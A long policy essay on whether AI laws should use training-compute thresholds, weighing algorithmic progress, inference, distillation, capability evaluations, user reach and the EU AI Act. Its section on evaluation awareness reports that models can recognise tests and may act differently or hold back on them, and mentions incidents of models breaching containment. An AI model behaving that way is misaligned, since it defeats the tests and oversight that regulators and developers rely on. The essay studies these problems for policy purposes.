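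*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that the filter helps startups. Somebody has to decide which systems to evaluate, it argues, and without a filter every new model would need expensive tests that large companies could afford but many startups could not. Most of the tests would also be wasted, because the capabilities that worried legislators, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, were likely to appear first in models trained with more compute than any before. Developers face a similar choice internally, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses how they can identify which training runs need more extensive evaluation.

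This is a good argument against testing everything, but it is weaker when the duties are light. If a law requires only a short public document, exempting a startup saves it little. The filter, however inexpensive, also helps only if dangerous models rarely fall below the threshold. Transformer concedes that it would miss some, and that OpenAI's o1, which gained much of its ability from training in reasoning, might be a sign that it will miss more. It suggests also covering any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. That would catch some of the missed models, but developers would first have to find out how capable their models were, which would require some of the testing the filter was meant to avoid.

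User numbers and capability test results aren't available before training, so they can't replace compute as a first filter. Heim and Koessler also considered *effective compute*, which adjusts the compute count for improvements in training methods. They advised regulators against using it because researchers had not agreed on how to measure it, and checking it could require access to a company's technical secrets.

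A compute filter is better suited to detecting a new danger than to containing it, because as training methods improve, developers of smaller models can reproduce capabilities that once took the largest training runs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that this delay is valuable, because tests on the first models with a dangerous capability give others a chance to prepare defenses before it spreads. This works only if the first such model is above the threshold and its developer or the government acts on the test results before smaller models gain the same capability.

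## Why does the report say training compute should not be used alone?

Despite these strengths, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone", for five reasons. Models for text, images and biology need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Training compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. Developers are shifting computation from training to inference, when the finished model runs. Distillation and artificial training data make it hard to decide what to count in the total. The chapter spends only a sentence or less on each weakness, so the reasoning has to come from the work it cites and from later research.

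### Hooker's argument

The chapter cites *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), a long essay by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model developer Cohere. Hooker argues that thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A fixed number works for something like birth weight, where doctors know which babies need extra care and the range hardly changes over the years. To set one for AI, a legislature would need to know how much danger comes with a given amount of compute, and that relationship would have to stay roughly the same, but Hooker thinks neither condition holds.

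Her evidence of change comes mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models. In about two years, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77%. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, has only 4.5% as many parameters as the older BLOOM 176B but easily beat it.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than the 6 × 10^23 for a model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. A new small model that beats an old large one may also still be far behind the largest new models. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that the most advanced language models had consistently been those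 trained with the most compute.

Hooker's doubts about predicting a model's skills from its compute are harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, not particular skills, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. A legislature that picks a number for the next several years must extrapolate a long way, and such forecasts are worst at that range. Hooker adds that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The harms that researchers had already linked to scale, such as toxic text and leaks of memorized personal data, appear in models far below either threshold.

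Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that Hooker's essay misjudges the purpose of a compute threshold. They want it only as a first filter, so they see unpredictability as a reason to test the largest models. Hooker recognizes this as a precautionary argument and asks governments to say which future dangers justify it, because time spent on hypothetical models leaves officials less time for the models people already use. Heim and Koessler's reply answers the objection that compute doesn't measure risk, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

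### Text, images and biology

Training compute depends on the size of a model and the amount of data, and both depend on the task. A model that answers questions on any subject needs far more of each than a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hooker found that many of the largest training runs in Epoch AI's database were for language models, while notable models for vision, biology and image generation had used much less compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialized biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. If a leading language model takes 10^26 operations, a leading biological tool might take 10^24 and fall far below the threshold.

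Biden's executive order tried to solve this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. By mid-2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times that many operations, and many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker saw no sign that these models were more dangerous than their predecessors, so the threshold may have been too low. The word "primarily" also left a loophole, because a developer could keep biological data just under half of the total and face only the general threshold. Galactica-120B, for instance, can work with biological sequences, although most of its training data was other material.

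Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological tools. Researchers know little about how such tools improve with scale, and data quality seems to matter more than it does for language models. The tools are also cheap to train, so a threshold low enough to cover them would no longer spare small developers. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

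A single threshold can also cover too many models. Each additional language increases the compute needed to train a language model to the same standard, so a developer that serves speakers of many languages may cross the threshold with a model that is no more dangerous than an English-only one below it.

The usual reply is that a threshold for general-purpose models was never meant to catch specialized tools, which other laws should cover. This is reasonable if those laws exist, and compute can still be used to compare one large language model with another. But accepting this reply means accepting part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since a law that aims to prevent biological catastrophes and uses only a general compute threshold will miss tools designed specifically for biology.

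### Better algorithms

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. For example, developers can remove duplicates from the training text or select the most useful parts, so the model learns as much from fewer tokens. Occasionally a new design changes the relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did for language models.

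To estimate the speed of this progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standardized tests. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from additional compute, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. When *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the members of each generation in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),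 or about 6.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would still cover the largest models but miss smaller ones as capable as the first model to cross it.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama generations imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to discard. They also lacked the data to test their assumption that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs. They measured average performance on benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and reasoning. The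 compute needed for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon, may fall faster or more slowly.

Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which considers only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any before them. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after pre-training. It contrasts this with an earlier study led by Ho, which covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and found a yearly factor of about 3.

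| Estimate | Yearly factor | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study led by Ho, pre-training only | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
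| MIRI, high end | 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

*Each row starts from a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.*

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute. This objection is a good reason not to read the figure as the general pace of research. But catch-up is what matters for a compute threshold, because the danger is that a model below the threshold will match one above it, and this happens sooner if the larger model was inefficient.

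Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that the required compute halves every six to eight months, and argues that they describe three different processes. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running models.

A regulator could respond to this objection by updating the threshold, but it isn't clear whether to raise or lower it. To keep covering the same capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. After two years at the sixfold rate, it would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and training a model at that level would cost only about $2 million even if computation became no cheaper. Startups and universities would then face duties written for the largest companies. Heim and Koessler therefore see efficiency as an argument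 for raising the threshold as well as for lowering it. The pressure to raise it could be strong, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 81 models would exceed even 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

Heim and Koessler also think the threshold might need to fall as fast as efficiency grows, but no faster. It could fall more slowly if society gets better at defending itself, for instance because AI helps to repair software faster than criminals can attack it, since the same capability would then be less dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed threshold to go wrong by default, and think it could cover large models that have turned out to be harmless while also missing small ones that have become dangerous.

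### Distribution and use

Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. One keeps its model inside the company, and the other lets anybody download it. Criminals can get only the second model, and its developer can't withdraw it. Bommasani and colleagues have this in mind when they write that compute has limited predictive power because it leaves out how models spread through the economy. Hooker gives a similar example in which two models may have used the same compute but pose very different risks, because only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

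A compute threshold normally applies to one model, but a product may combine several models with a search engine and other software. If a company linked five models, each trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26, but none of the five would exceed 10^26. Hooker notes that the policies of the time did not say whether to add up the compute of combined models. Epoch AI observes that what a model can do in practice depends heavily on tools such as web search and code execution, which developers can add without further training.

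Heim and Koessler argue that compute gives some indirect indication of how much a model will be used, because people tend to rely more on capable models. They still accept that risk depends on much else, including how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves. They would leave particular applications to other rules, and would consider combining compute with the number of users so that the law also covers the most widely used models.

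This is an argument for using compute as one part of a larger body of law. A state with a compute threshold and few other AI rules would still have the gap. Lowering the threshold would not close it, because training compute does not indicate whether a hospital relies on a model or whether the model's developer has published it.

### Computation after training

A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 10^16. If the user has it make 100 such attempts and keeps the best, it uses about 10^18, ten thousand times as much as for the short answer. The final answer may be far better even though the model's training compute hasn't changed.

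Running 10^18 operations is also cheap. Under the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilization, one H100 could do it in about 34 minutes for roughly a dollar. The real cost would be higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but it would do little to deter someone planning a serious crime.

Hooker cites an estimate that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. Some of these techniques require little extra computation. For example, a developer can let a model look up documents, or a user can paste an entire book into the prompt. That book could contain sensitive biological data that the developer had left out of training.

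Heim and Koessler accepted the same range in 2024, but thought that better techniques applied after training were unlikely to let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute, and that some of these techniques worked better on large models. They suggested that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 later that year, cast doubt on this prediction. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. On their scale, o1 at its high setting scored 2.28, compared with 1.77 for the earlier GPT-4o. With their average value for *k*, a gain of that size would take about 21 times as much training compute without better methods. Calculating separately for the three Llama generations gives a range of 13 to 70 times. The conversion is rough,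 and the two models may differ in other ways, but it puts the gain at or above the top of the range that Heim and Koessler had accepted. By this estimate, the gain also equals about two years of growth in training compute, which was then increasing fourfold each year.

How much of the gain came from inference is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but within the same few months developers also used more inference compute, made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. One of the four measures, based on a programming test in which models have only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting, which suggests that the new training methods were responsible for at least part of the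 gain on the other measures.

A law can count reinforcement learning as training, but it can't sensibly include inference by users after release in a training total. Even if the law counts all the training, the total becomes harder to interpret. Epoch AI explains that a unit of compute used for reasoning training often improves a model more than the same amount used for other training after the initial run. Two models with equal totals can therefore have very different abilities, depending on how their developers divided the compute.

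In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute is still informative. More inference compute improves results, but if two models are built with similar methods and given the same amount of inference compute, the one trained with more compute will probably be more capable. The most powerful systems should therefore use a great deal of both, so a training compute threshold would still cover them.

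This is a good reason to think that training compute still matters, but it is less useful for judging models below the threshold, because users don't hold inference fixed. If one model is trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and another with 2 × 10^26, the larger one may be better whenever both reason for the same time. But the smaller one may match the larger one's quick answers if it reasons for a hundred times as long. If those quick answers were already dangerous, the smaller model could be dangerous too, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 would require tests of only the larger one. Arnold and Bernardo concede that a threshold based solely on training compute could miss models that rely heavily on inference.

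### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation gives a smaller "student" model some of the ability of a stronger "teacher" model without repeating the teacher's training. Synthetic data is a broader term for training material that models generate, whether or not it is meant to copy a particular teacher.

When one model is trained on another's output, its training compute is ambiguous because it depends on what is counted. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes another 10^24 operations. A student model with 20 billion parameters is then trained on this text, which takes 1.2 × 10^23. The student's training compute is 1.2 × 10^23 if only its own training counts, about 1.1 × 10^24 if generating the text counts too, and just over 2 × 10^26 if the teacher's training is also included.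 The largest total is more than 1,600 times the smallest, and only the largest exceeds 10^26.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which the California report cites, gives DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of a reported figure that omits part of a model's development. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, the model had benefited greatly from distillation of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, but the figure left out the cost of training R1. Their example concerns money, but the same omission would also lower a count of operations. They warn that a law with such a gap would encourage developers to move as much work as possible into the activities it exempts.

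Distillation is common enough to complicate research as well as law. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data before estimating algorithmic progress, because a distilled model's final training run does not account for all the compute behind its abilities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability to developers distilling their best models into smaller "mini" versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation as a way a developer could build a comparably capable model while staying below a threshold, though it relies on earlier work rather than new measurements.

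To address this, Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train the teacher model and generate the data toward the student model's total. This works best when one company owns both models. A developer that pays for access to another company's model usually can't know how much compute went into the answers, so Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on market prices. They would generally not count the compute behind models that others have released for free, because records of how those models were made are often poor. A developer could then distill a powerful free model from another company and add almost nothing to its own total.

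Counting the teacher's training compute would bring in harmless students as well as the capable ones that are missed when it is left out. In the example, every student of that teacher would exceed 10^26 operations, including a tiny one that only corrected spelling. A student's ability depends on what it learned from the teacher, and neither total measures that.

A defender of compute as a first filter can accept all of this and still point out that a distilled model has to learn from a teacher model, and that a threshold covering the teacher allows tests before anyone distills it. Whether the law should also cover distilled models is a separate question.

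### A new number or a different measure?

Algorithmic efficiency is the clearest reason to change the compute threshold. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same capability, and a regulator that knew the rate of change could lower the threshold to match. Text, images and biology also need different thresholds, at least where more compute reliably produces more capable models. Researchers have not established this for biology, so compute itself may be the wrong measure there.

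No threshold would make training compute reflect a model's distribution and use, so that objection is to the measure itself. The growth of inference is mostly an objection to the measure too. A lower threshold provides a margin of safety, but the margin needed depends on how much computation users later choose to spend. Distillation first requires a better definition of what to count. It is also partly an objection to the measure, because even a complete count can greatly overstate a student model's ability.

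Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, so that regulators always examine the top 5% to 10% of models. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line moves as wages grow. Heim and Koessler mention another version, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model.

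Automatic adjustment would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would no longer correspond to a particular danger. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold in a year, and a threshold tied to it grows at the same rate. If algorithms become six times as efficient that year, the capability that the threshold originally marked would take a sixth of the compute, and the threshold would be 24 times too high to catch it. Hooker's percentage rule also has the drawback that a developer about to start training can't know how its model will rank against others that don't exist yet.

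Hooker proposes fixing the measure itself by ranking models on an index that combines compute with other indicators. These would include tests for the specific dangers that worry the government, such as tests of relevant biological skills if the concern is biological weapons. The index would cover much of what compute misses, including the effects of reasoning and distillation, but a regulator could calculate it in full only after the model had been trained and tested.

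## What would risk evaluations and downstream impact add?

Hooker's index would depend partly on tests of what a finished model can do. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations or observed downstream impact "promising" for safety and corporate governance laws, though they see practical problems with both. Such laws usually target malicious use, social harms from widespread use, or both, so these measures fit the laws' purpose better than compute does.

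Risk evaluations and downstream impact avoid several weaknesses of training compute. A test of the finished model reflects everything its developer did to improve it, including better algorithms and distillation, so nobody has to decide which computation to count. Downstream impact reflects how the developer distributed the model. Inference compute is still a problem, because tests will understate the risk if evaluators allow a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than a determined criminal would.

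Leading developers already set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum considers capability thresholds a practical compromise between compute thresholds and limits on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators set such limits for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for AI. The Forum also warns that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

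Bommasani and colleagues hope these frameworks will help the industry agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, and that outside auditors will apply the same standards to every company. For now, each company writes its own, so the frameworks are a weak basis for a law.

### Which results can a regulator trust?

Bommasani and colleagues do not say which evaluations are trustworthy enough to base a threshold on. They suggest that the American and British governments' AI institutes, which test models before release, may provide some guidance.

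In its comments on the March draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said outsiders can't easily compare companies' results because companies use different methods to assess the same danger. It added that the science is so new that outsiders can't assume a company's tests are sound, even if the company ran them in good faith. For example, OpenAI and Epoch AI got substantially different scores when they tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the same mathematics benchmark. If a law had set a threshold between the two scores, the model's legal status would have depended on who ran the test. The Center wants developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat their tests, and to give qualified outsiders access to models before release.

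The European Union is trying to build up the evaluation profession. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, with results presented in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. But a threshold also requires agreement on which test result should bring heavier duties, which is harder to settle than who may run the test.

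Evidence has grown that models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for measuring how well models recognize tests and how recognizable each test is.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. Signs that a model had recognized a test appeared in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude Opus 4.7 also mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

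The effect of this recognition on behavior is less clear. When Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress remarks about being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that the effect varies between models in size and direction.

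These findings may be compatible, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. If researchers compare transcripts where the model mentions the test with transcripts where it doesn't, the model may have recognized the test in both groups. The comparison would then show little difference even if recognition had a large effect.

A law with an evaluation threshold would have to specify how to treat a model that has no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports one such case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that produces a limited claim instead of a capability score. This is more careful, but a regulator would still have to decide from that claim whether the model meets the threshold.

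Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters more for tests of what it tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or its developer may have trained it to fail. A result that reveals a danger is therefore stronger evidence than one that suggests safety.

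### Results that arrive late

Developers can test a finished model only after training, so a threshold based on evaluations comes too late for some precautions, such as excluding dangerous biological data from training. Testing partly trained versions would give some warning, but a dangerous skill might appear only near the end of training.

Even after release, it isn't obvious when to test a model. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that developers increasingly release frequent small updates to existing models. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 50% on a test of hacking skill, and a model scores 40%. Six updates that each add two points would bring it to 52%, even if none seemed important enough to justify new tests. The Center suggests that developers publish reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases. An evaluation threshold would need tests on a similar schedule.

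Evidence of downstream impact arrives even later. A threshold of one million users has no effect until a million people use the model. This delay may be acceptable for harms that build up gradually, such as biased hiring, because a regulator can still limit the damage. But it makes the threshold useless against a catastrophe that a single user could cause in the first week after release.

### Who can count the users?

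Bommasani and colleagues warn that developers may not know how people use their models, especially open ones, and that governments may need other ways to monitor the market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes one way to do this. It defines a model's *reach* as the number of people who interact with it directly, such as by typing a question into a chatbot. People who read an article written by a model are excluded, because otherwise nearly every internet user could count as a user of every major model.

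Röttger and colleagues reject the measures that would be easiest for outsiders to collect. Download counts, academic citations and news coverage indicate a model's popularity, but not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because people may know they use ChatGPT but not which model version answers them. The companies that provide access have better information, because they can count the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests each month. For unregistered visitors, they can count internet addresses, although one person may use several.

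Counting users is harder when businesses connect their software to a model through a programming interface, or API. Suppose a hosting company offers an open model to 200 businesses, and one of them uses it to run a chatbot with 3 million users. The hosting company sees only 200 users. Röttger and colleagues would require the chatbot company to report its users too, and the regulator would add the two figures to get 3,000,200. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

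This would solve much of the problem of open models, because the companies that provide access would report the users that the developer can't see. It would not count individuals who run a model on their own computers, but Röttger and colleagues think there are too few of them to affect a threshold that would probably be in the millions. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they are concerned with how biased or misleading answers gradually influence a whole society. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But for a law against catastrophic misuse, one criminal running a downloaded model in private may matter more than a million ordinary users.

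A user count also doesn't show what people use a model for. Röttger and colleagues leave out the risks of using models in critical settings such as health care and finance. If 500 large employers used a model to screen applicants, it might affect millions of people but have only a few thousand direct users. Reports of harm could reveal such cases. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, but they admit that underreporting is common. Even mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines has had low compliance.

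### The EU's two routes

Bommasani and colleagues give the EU's AI Act as an example of a law that doesn't rely on a single measure. Under Article 51 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold.

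The European Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when making such a decision. Besides model size, data and test results, these include the number of registered end users. They also include the kinds of input and output a model handles, as shown in *Annex XIII*, a copy of the text from the compliance firm Prighter. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, although neither affects the compute total.

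One of the criteria is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission still has to assess the model as a whole, so reaching that number doesn't automatically trigger the heavier duties, whereas a model above 10^25 operations faces them by default.

The heavier duties also suit risks from dangerous capabilities better than risks from wide use. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which tells developers how to comply. The four main risks selected in that draft all came from advanced capabilities. Protecting a model against theft doesn't reduce political bias in a popular chatbot, though more general duties, such as assessing and documenting risks, can help with both kinds of risk.

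The Act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert requires a simple majority of the panel. An alert allows the Commission to request documents and evaluate the model, and may lead it to designate the model as a systemic risk.

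In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until the Commission gained full investigative powers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so the panel couldn't send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months. In the meantime, the Commission relied on information from developers, who had to notify it when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and held technical discussions with them.

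The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer at the compliance firm Prighter.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November 2026. Panel members had contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. They were still defining the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, weapons and other risks. The announcement mentions no qualified alert and no designation under Annex XIII. The questions went to two of the best-known developers, so they don't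 show whether the panel can find a small, dangerous model that few people have heard of.

### AND or OR?

How a law combines its measures determines which models it can cover. Consider three invented models and a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Alder is a large general-purpose model that can give substantial help with cyberattacks. Birch is equally large but has no dangerous abilities. Clover is a small model that a developer distilled from Alder using only 10^24 operations, and it can help with cyberattacks nearly as well. Suppose for now that tests identify dangerous models perfectly.

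| Condition for heavier duties | Alder: large, dangerous | Birch: large, harmless | Clover: small, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above the threshold | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Compute above the threshold AND a bad evaluation | Covered | Not covered | Missed |
| Compute above the threshold OR a bad evaluation | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A bad evaluation, whatever the compute | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

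A rule that requires both high compute and a bad evaluation result correctly excludes Birch but still misses Clover. Better tests wouldn't help, because Clover doesn't meet the compute condition. If compute remains part of the rule, the rule can cover Clover only if meeting either condition is enough. A rule based on evaluations alone would classify all three models correctly, but someone would have to test every model, and no duties could apply before training.

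A first filter is an AND design carried out in two steps. The law selects models by compute, then evaluators test them, and only those with bad results face the heavier duties. Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute with capability tests in this way, so that the tests make up for compute's limitations. The tests can spare harmless large models the heavier duties, but they can't catch dangerous small models that the compute threshold has already excluded. Arnold and Bernardo recognize part of this problem elsewhere in their comments, saying that rules about specific risks may have to cover distilled models to remain effective.

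Imperfect tests weaken an AND rule further. Suppose that 90% of dangerous models exceed the compute threshold and that tests detect 80% of dangerous models, whatever their size. An AND rule would then catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. If evaluators tested every model, an OR rule would miss only the 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% that fall below the threshold and go undetected by the tests, so it would catch 98%. Evaluation awareness could widen this gap. If Alder recognized its tests and hid its capabilities, an AND rule would exempt it, but an OR rule would still cover it because of its compute. This is a reason to keep some duties, such as security and reporting, for every model above the compute threshold, even if tests find no danger.

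Under an OR rule, somebody still has to test Clover. If evaluators test only models above the compute threshold, they will not discover that Clover is dangerous. Testing every model would lose the savings that justified a first filter. In the worse case of the earlier example, with 1,000 models and tests at $1 million each, testing only the 20 models above the threshold found three of the ten dangerous ones. Suppose that outside researchers, users or a scientific panel also flag 30 smaller models, including five of the seven dangerous ones the filter missed. Testing all 50 would cost $50 million and find eight of the ten, while testing all 1,000 would cost $1 billion and find all ten.

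The result depends on the quality of the warnings. If officials instead picked 30 of the 980 smaller models at random, they would find about 0.2 dangerous ones on average, and usually none. Useful clues might include a close relationship to a dangerous larger model, surprisingly good benchmark results or reports of harm. In the EU, any of these might give the scientific panel reason to suspect that Clover was as capable as models above the threshold.

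For the same reason, a law needs to cover models with high downstream impact even if they fall below the compute threshold. A law that covered only models with both high compute and many users would miss a small, biased model that millions of people relied on.

Bommasani and colleagues' advice not to use compute alone is therefore incomplete until lawmakers decide how to combine it with other measures. A legislature could follow that advice, and the suggestion to use compute as a first filter, by requiring every covered model to meet a second condition too. The law would then cover fewer models than one based on compute alone, and better algorithms and distillation would still let dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues praise the EU's scientific panel because it can identify models that the numerical thresholds miss, but they don't explain that a first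 filter cannot do this by itself. Their advice works better if the law uses compute to select models for routine testing and also lets a regulator order tests of smaller models when there is evidence of danger. They also urge governments to develop the infrastructure for evaluations and market monitoring, which would be most valuable for these smaller models because developers would otherwise have no legal duty to test them.

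## What exactly did the report recommend, and how did it change from the draft?

The working group's advice on compute became firmer between March and June 2025. In the March draft, it called compute thresholds "currently the most attractive cost-level thresholds" and advised lawmakers to combine them with other metrics. In the final version, it began the same guidance by stating that cost-level thresholds "such as training compute should not be used alone". It added, more tentatively, that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they "may function best" as a first filter.

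### From "most attractive" to "if used at all"

The two versions disagree less than these phrases suggest. Advice to combine compute with other metrics already implies not using it alone, and *Training Compute Thresholds* had told regulators much the same in 2024. The final version also keeps a weaker form of the draft's praise, with Bommasani and colleagues writing that compute "may still be the most attractive option" among cost-level metrics. In both versions they rank it only against other measures of what goes into a model, not against risk evaluations or user numbers.

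The report ranks them this way because dataset size and monetary cost are hard to calibrate across developers. Suppose two companies each use 56 million chip-hours, enough for about 10^26 operations. If one pays $1.50 per chip-hour and the other pays $3, they spend $84 million and $168 million on the same amount of training. A $100 million threshold based on actual spending would cover only the second company. SB 1047 avoided this particular problem by using average cloud prices.

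The emphasis changed most. The praise for compute became a qualification near the end, and "if used at all" allows for a law that doesn't use compute. The June wording is also more specific about the role of compute, since using it as a first filter is only one of many ways to combine it with other measures.

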